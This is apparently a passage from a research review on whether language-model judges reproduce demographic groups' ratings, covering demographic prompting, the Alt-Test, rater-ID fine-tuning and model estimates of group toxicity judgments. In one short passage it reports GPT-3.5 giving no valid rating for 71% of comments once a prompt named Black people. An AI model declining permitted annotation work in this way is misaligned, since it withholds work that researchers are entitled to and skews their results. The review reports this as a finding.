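The Alt-Test, an earlier method that some of the same researchers published in 2025, produced different results again. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining raters about as well as that person does. A model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters. Nine of the eleven models passed on DICES-350, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which clearly failed the AltRA-Test. A model can pass the Alt-Test even if it fails against everyone in a small group. But the test gives a result for each rater, so a researcher could check whether a model's failures are mostly against raters from one group.

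### Opposite conclusions from too little data

The two studies seem to conflict, since one found no group that stood out and the other found one that three models failed. But they tested different claims with different models, and they treat uncertainty in opposite ways:

| | Movva and colleagues | Omar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they tested | whether GPT-4's ratings follow some groups' average verdicts more closely than others' | whether a model can replace one member of a group without lowering agreement too much |
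| Assumption until the data show otherwise | the group makes no difference | the model is not a good enough substitute |
| Likely result with too little data | no difference found | the model fails |
| Groups | ten, by race and gender combined | 13, by age, education, gender or race |

With few raters, the permutation test tends to make a model look as if it treats groups equally, while the AltRA-Test tends to make it look unfit. Failing in one group and passing in another also does not show that the model treats the groups differently, because the two results may fall just on either side of the passing threshold.

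Combining the two methods would give a more direct answer. A researcher could run the AltRA-Test on thousands of random sets of 22 raters from the same pool and count how often a model does as badly as it did with the real Latinx raters. The failure would be unremarkable if that happened in a fifth of the random sets, but if it happened in only one in a thousand, something about this group would need explaining. The researcher could then repeat the comparison using the model's direct agreement with each rater, which does not depend on how well the group's members agree with each other, to find out whether the cause was the model or the group's unusually high agreement. DICES-350 already contains the human labels for both checks.

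## Prompting a judge to answer as a member of a group

Demographic prompting names a gender, race, age or education level in the prompt and tells the judge to answer as a member of that group. It can be tried if a judge agrees more with White raters than with Black raters without such a prompt. The method takes almost no extra work and requires no labels from the group. In tests on ratings of texts, it has not reliably brought models closer to the group named, and it has often moved them further from Black raters.

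### What a successful prompt would do

Occhipinti and colleagues put a short profile in front of the question. A prompt for an offensiveness rating looks roughly like this:

> In terms of race or ethnicity, you are Black. How offensive do you find this Reddit comment? Answer from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive).

If the prompt works, the model's rating should move by as much as the group really differs from the average. Let $e$ be the amount by which the unconditioned judge's ratings exceed the average of all raters, $d$ the amount by which the group's ratings exceed it, and $\Delta$ the change that the profile causes. The judge's error for the group is then

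$$e - d \ \text{ without the profile}, \qquad e - d + \Delta \ \text{ with it}$$

A faithful profile has $\Delta = d$, which leaves an error of $e$, so the judge is as accurate for the group as it was for raters in general. This can be less accurate than using no profile. Suppose a judge rates comments 0.4 points higher than raters in general do, and a group rates them 0.2 points higher. Without a profile, the judge's ratings are 0.2 points too high for that group. A faithful profile raises them by another 0.2 points, doubling the error to 0.4. Researchers therefore need to check both whether the rating moves by the right amount and whether agreement with the group improves.

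A profile can shift a judge's ratings too far, as happened with the comment described earlier that four men and four women rated. Both groups averaged 2.5 on the five-point scale, and Llama 70B averaged about 3.5 without a profile. With a man's profile, it averaged about 2.5, and its similarity to the men's ratings rose from 0.76 to 0.91. With a woman's profile, it averaged 1.2 and put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Two of the women had chosen that rating, but the other two had chosen 3 and 5, so similarity to the women's ratings rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

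### Gains for some groups and losses for others

Across all three tasks, adding a profile raised similarity to the named group for 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it raised similarity for five, lowered it for five and left two unchanged, and the average effect was close to zero. Larger models did not benefit more than smaller ones.

The average for instruction-tuned models combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Profiles brought these models slightly closer to White raters, men, and people with a college degree or a high school education. They moved the models away from women, Asian and Black raters, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss for a single trait was 0.033, for Black raters.

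Most of the losses in similarity were on offensiveness. Similarity there fell by 0.074 for Black raters (about 0.3 points on the rating scale), by 0.035 each for Asian raters and women, and by 0.087 for Black women, the largest loss in the study. On intimacy, only Black raters had a clear loss (0.018), and on politeness none of these groups did. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which systematically tested combinations of traits, also warns that adding more traits can reduce agreement.

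The number of raters in each group is less of a problem here than in comparisons between groups, because predictions with and without a profile are compared with the same human ratings. But the offensiveness results still depend on only about 33 Black raters.

The gains are less robust than the losses. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the test with an interview-style prompt, which presented the profile as the model's own first-person statement. The loss for Black raters grew, and the average effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups, including White raters and men.

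### How far the ratings moved

Occhipinti and colleagues also compared the shift that each profile caused with the group's real difference from the average. They put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 equals 0.04 points on the original scale. These are the results for offensiveness:

| Profile | Group's real difference from average | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
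|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |

The "Black" profile raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by about 50% more than the real difference. The "woman" profile raised them by 0.039, although women's ratings were almost exactly average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles activate a stereotype of who takes offence.

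Exaggeration alone can't explain the loss of agreement. If a judge's ratings started at the overall average, they would be 0.052 too low for Black raters without the profile and 0.028 too high with it, so the profile would reduce the error. The profile of a Black man raised ratings by 0.063, almost exactly the real difference of 0.061, but agreement with Black men still fell. Either the models already rated comments too high for this group, or they raised their ratings on the wrong comments.

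A profile's effect on agreement depended on the models' initial ratings. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised offensiveness ratings, the more agreement fell, with a correlation of −0.93. For politeness, the correlation was +0.75 because the models initially rated emails too low. Almost any increase in politeness ratings therefore improved agreement, even though only 5 of the 11 profiles moved ratings in the direction of the group's real difference. For example, Asian raters' politeness ratings were 0.027 below average, but the "Asian" profile raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.029.

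A push that all profiles share can also mask what a model has learned about differences between groups. Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes it:

| Comparison | Real difference | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
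| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |

By this measure, instruction-tuned models came close to two of the real differences, exaggerated one, reversed two, and showed one that was not real. A developer would need ratings from the groups themselves to tell these cases apart, but demographic prompting was supposed to make such ratings unnecessary.

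A profile raises a judge's agreement with a group's preference labels only if most of the choices it changes are ones that disagreed with the group's majority. If a judge agrees with the majority on 80% of pairs and a profile reverses its choice on a random 10% of all pairs, agreement falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, even if the group does differ from other people on 10% of pairs.

### Is instruction tuning to blame?

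Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes the split between groups. They compared 11 models before and after tuning. Profiles improved the base models' agreement with every group, but the tuned versions showed the split. Without a profile, the tuned versions' similarity to people's ratings was 0.077 higher than the base models', so tuning did not make the models worse judges in general.

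The comparison cannot show which part of the tuning is responsible. Developers usually combine example conversations, preference labels and safety training, and any of these could train a model to predict that certain groups will take offence. The prompts also differed slightly, since the tuned models received them in a chat format and the base models as plain text.

The base models' gains also do not show that they represented each group faithfully. Without a profile, they rated comments as too offensive, and most profiles lowered their ratings, which would improve agreement with nearly any group. Their ratings barely changed for the "Black" profile, although Black raters differed most from the average. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "You own a bicycle", would show how much of the gain comes from having any extra text in the prompt. With a profile, the base models' most probable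 rating also matched the group's most common one more often, so the gains do not come merely from spreading probability more widely.

### Similar results with other models and prompts

Sun and colleagues asked nine models how a person from a named group would rate a text, instead of telling the model that it belonged to the group. They then tested whether naming the group brought the rating closer to that group's average. This table counts the models with a statistically significant change:

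| Group named | Offensiveness: closer | Offensiveness: further away | Politeness: closer | Politeness: further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Black | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Asian | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Men | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Women | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

On offensiveness, naming White people in the prompt raised agreement most consistently, as it did for Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned models. The politeness results differ from theirs, since naming a group lowered agreement more often than it raised it. Both studies used the same politeness data, so the difference probably comes from the models, the prompts or the measure of agreement.

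Refusals make some of the gains doubtful. Naming Black people in the prompt appeared to improve GPT-3.5's offensiveness ratings, but the model then gave no valid rating for 71% of the comments, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group. The gain therefore applies only to the comments it still rated. GPT-4 always gave a rating. Naming Black people did not significantly change its error on offensiveness but increased its error on politeness by 0.13 points.

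Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) used fuller profiles in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. They gave four models a gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, and asked whether tweets were sexist. Accuracy fell by 1 to 6 percentage points in six of the eight combinations of model and language, stayed the same in one and rose in one. The test used 326 English and 366 Spanish tweets, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

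Mohammadi and colleagues scored the models against the majority of all raters, so a profile could have lowered a model's accuracy by making it faithfully reproduce a minority's view. Their study therefore also doesn't test whether a profile brings a model closer to a group.

They also report that demographic factors account for 8% of the variance in people's labels, which would limit how much even a perfect profile could help. But that figure appears to measure something else. Their statistical model gives a variance of 33.72 for differences between tweets, 5.54 for differences between individual raters and 0.30 for language. Logistic models of this kind also assume a fixed residual variance of $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29, and

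$$\frac{3.29}{33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29} = 7.7\%$$

The 8% is therefore probably this residual, not an estimate of demographic influence. In the same calculation, differences between tweets account for 79% of the variance and differences between individual raters for 13%.

### Learning from a person's own labels

*Beyond Demographics* tested whether training would enable a model to use demographic details, by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings on the five DEMO tasks. One version was given only the text, another was also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third was given an arbitrary number that identified the rater. The number lets the model link all of a person's past ratings and learn, for instance, that rater 42 is hard to offend.

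When the model predicted how these same raters would judge new texts, demographic details helped a little and ID numbers helped much more. Adding demographic details to the ID numbers brought no further improvement. With the ID numbers, the model's predictions also came closer to the actual spread of ratings on texts that divided people.

Even the small gain from demographics seems to come from details that identify individual raters. Only one person who rated offensiveness was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so that description identifies him. Seventeen were White women in their fifties with a college degree. The model's predictions improved most for people with unique profiles and did not improve consistently for those with common ones.

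For people whose ratings the model had never seen, demographic details and numbers gave at most a negligible improvement over the text alone. Past labels are therefore much more useful than demographics, but only for the people who supplied them. A developer can use them to model raters whose labels it already has, but not to represent a group from which it has no raters.

### When a model's estimate is better than a human label

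Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the best case for using models to represent groups. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call a comment toxic, rather than having them answer as a member of the group. For 120 online comments, they compared the answers with the judgments of about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people per comment. Other people also estimated these percentages.

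A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many others would find a comment toxic, so averaging several people's estimates soon stopped improving accuracy. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a few yes-or-no labels are a poor guide to a percentage. If a share $f$ of a group would call a comment toxic, the average squared error of $n$ labels is

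$$\frac{f(1-f)}{n}$$

With $f$ = 0.7, the expected squared error of estimating $f$ is 0.07 from three labels and 0.042 from five. A model as accurate as three to five labels is therefore typically wrong by 20 to 26 percentage points. Ten labels reduce the typical error to about 14 points, and 20 labels to about 10. Asking the same model again helps little, because it makes nearly the same mistake each time.

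On the DICES chatbot conversations, estimates had larger errors for Black raters than for White raters, although the dataset contains similar numbers of each. Errors also grew as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated Black or Latina women. Part of that increase probably comes from the human ratings, because an average over a handful of raters is unreliable.

Amin and colleagues also found evidence that tuning shifts a model's estimates. When Gemma 3 12B estimated women's judgments, its average bias was about 1 percentage point before tuning and 10 points after. For Ministral 14B, the bias rose from about 2 points to 9. The researchers suggest that safety training makes models more cautious about toxicity, but they could not isolate that stage either. Letting models reason before answering often made the estimates worse, especially for non-binary people, because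 the models switched from estimating people's reactions to applying the definition of toxicity themselves.

These results are compatible with the failures of demographic prompting. Amin and colleagues compared models with people, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues compared each model with itself. A model can estimate women's judgments better than one woman's label does and still become less accurate when it is told it is a woman. The percentage question may also be easier for models. Amin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they act them out.

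A model can also estimate a group's judgments well without predicting how the group differs from others. If 70% of men and 76% of women call a comment toxic, a model that answers 73% for both is only 3 points off for each group, but it predicts no difference between them. When Amin and colleagues tested how well the differences between men's and non-binary people's judgments could be predicted from comment to comment, human estimates were significantly better than those of most models. GPT-4 also failed to predict which groups would object to DICES conversations. A developer with only one or two labels from a group could reasonably use a model's percentage estimate instead, but would still need people from that group to find the items on which the group disagrees with everyone else.
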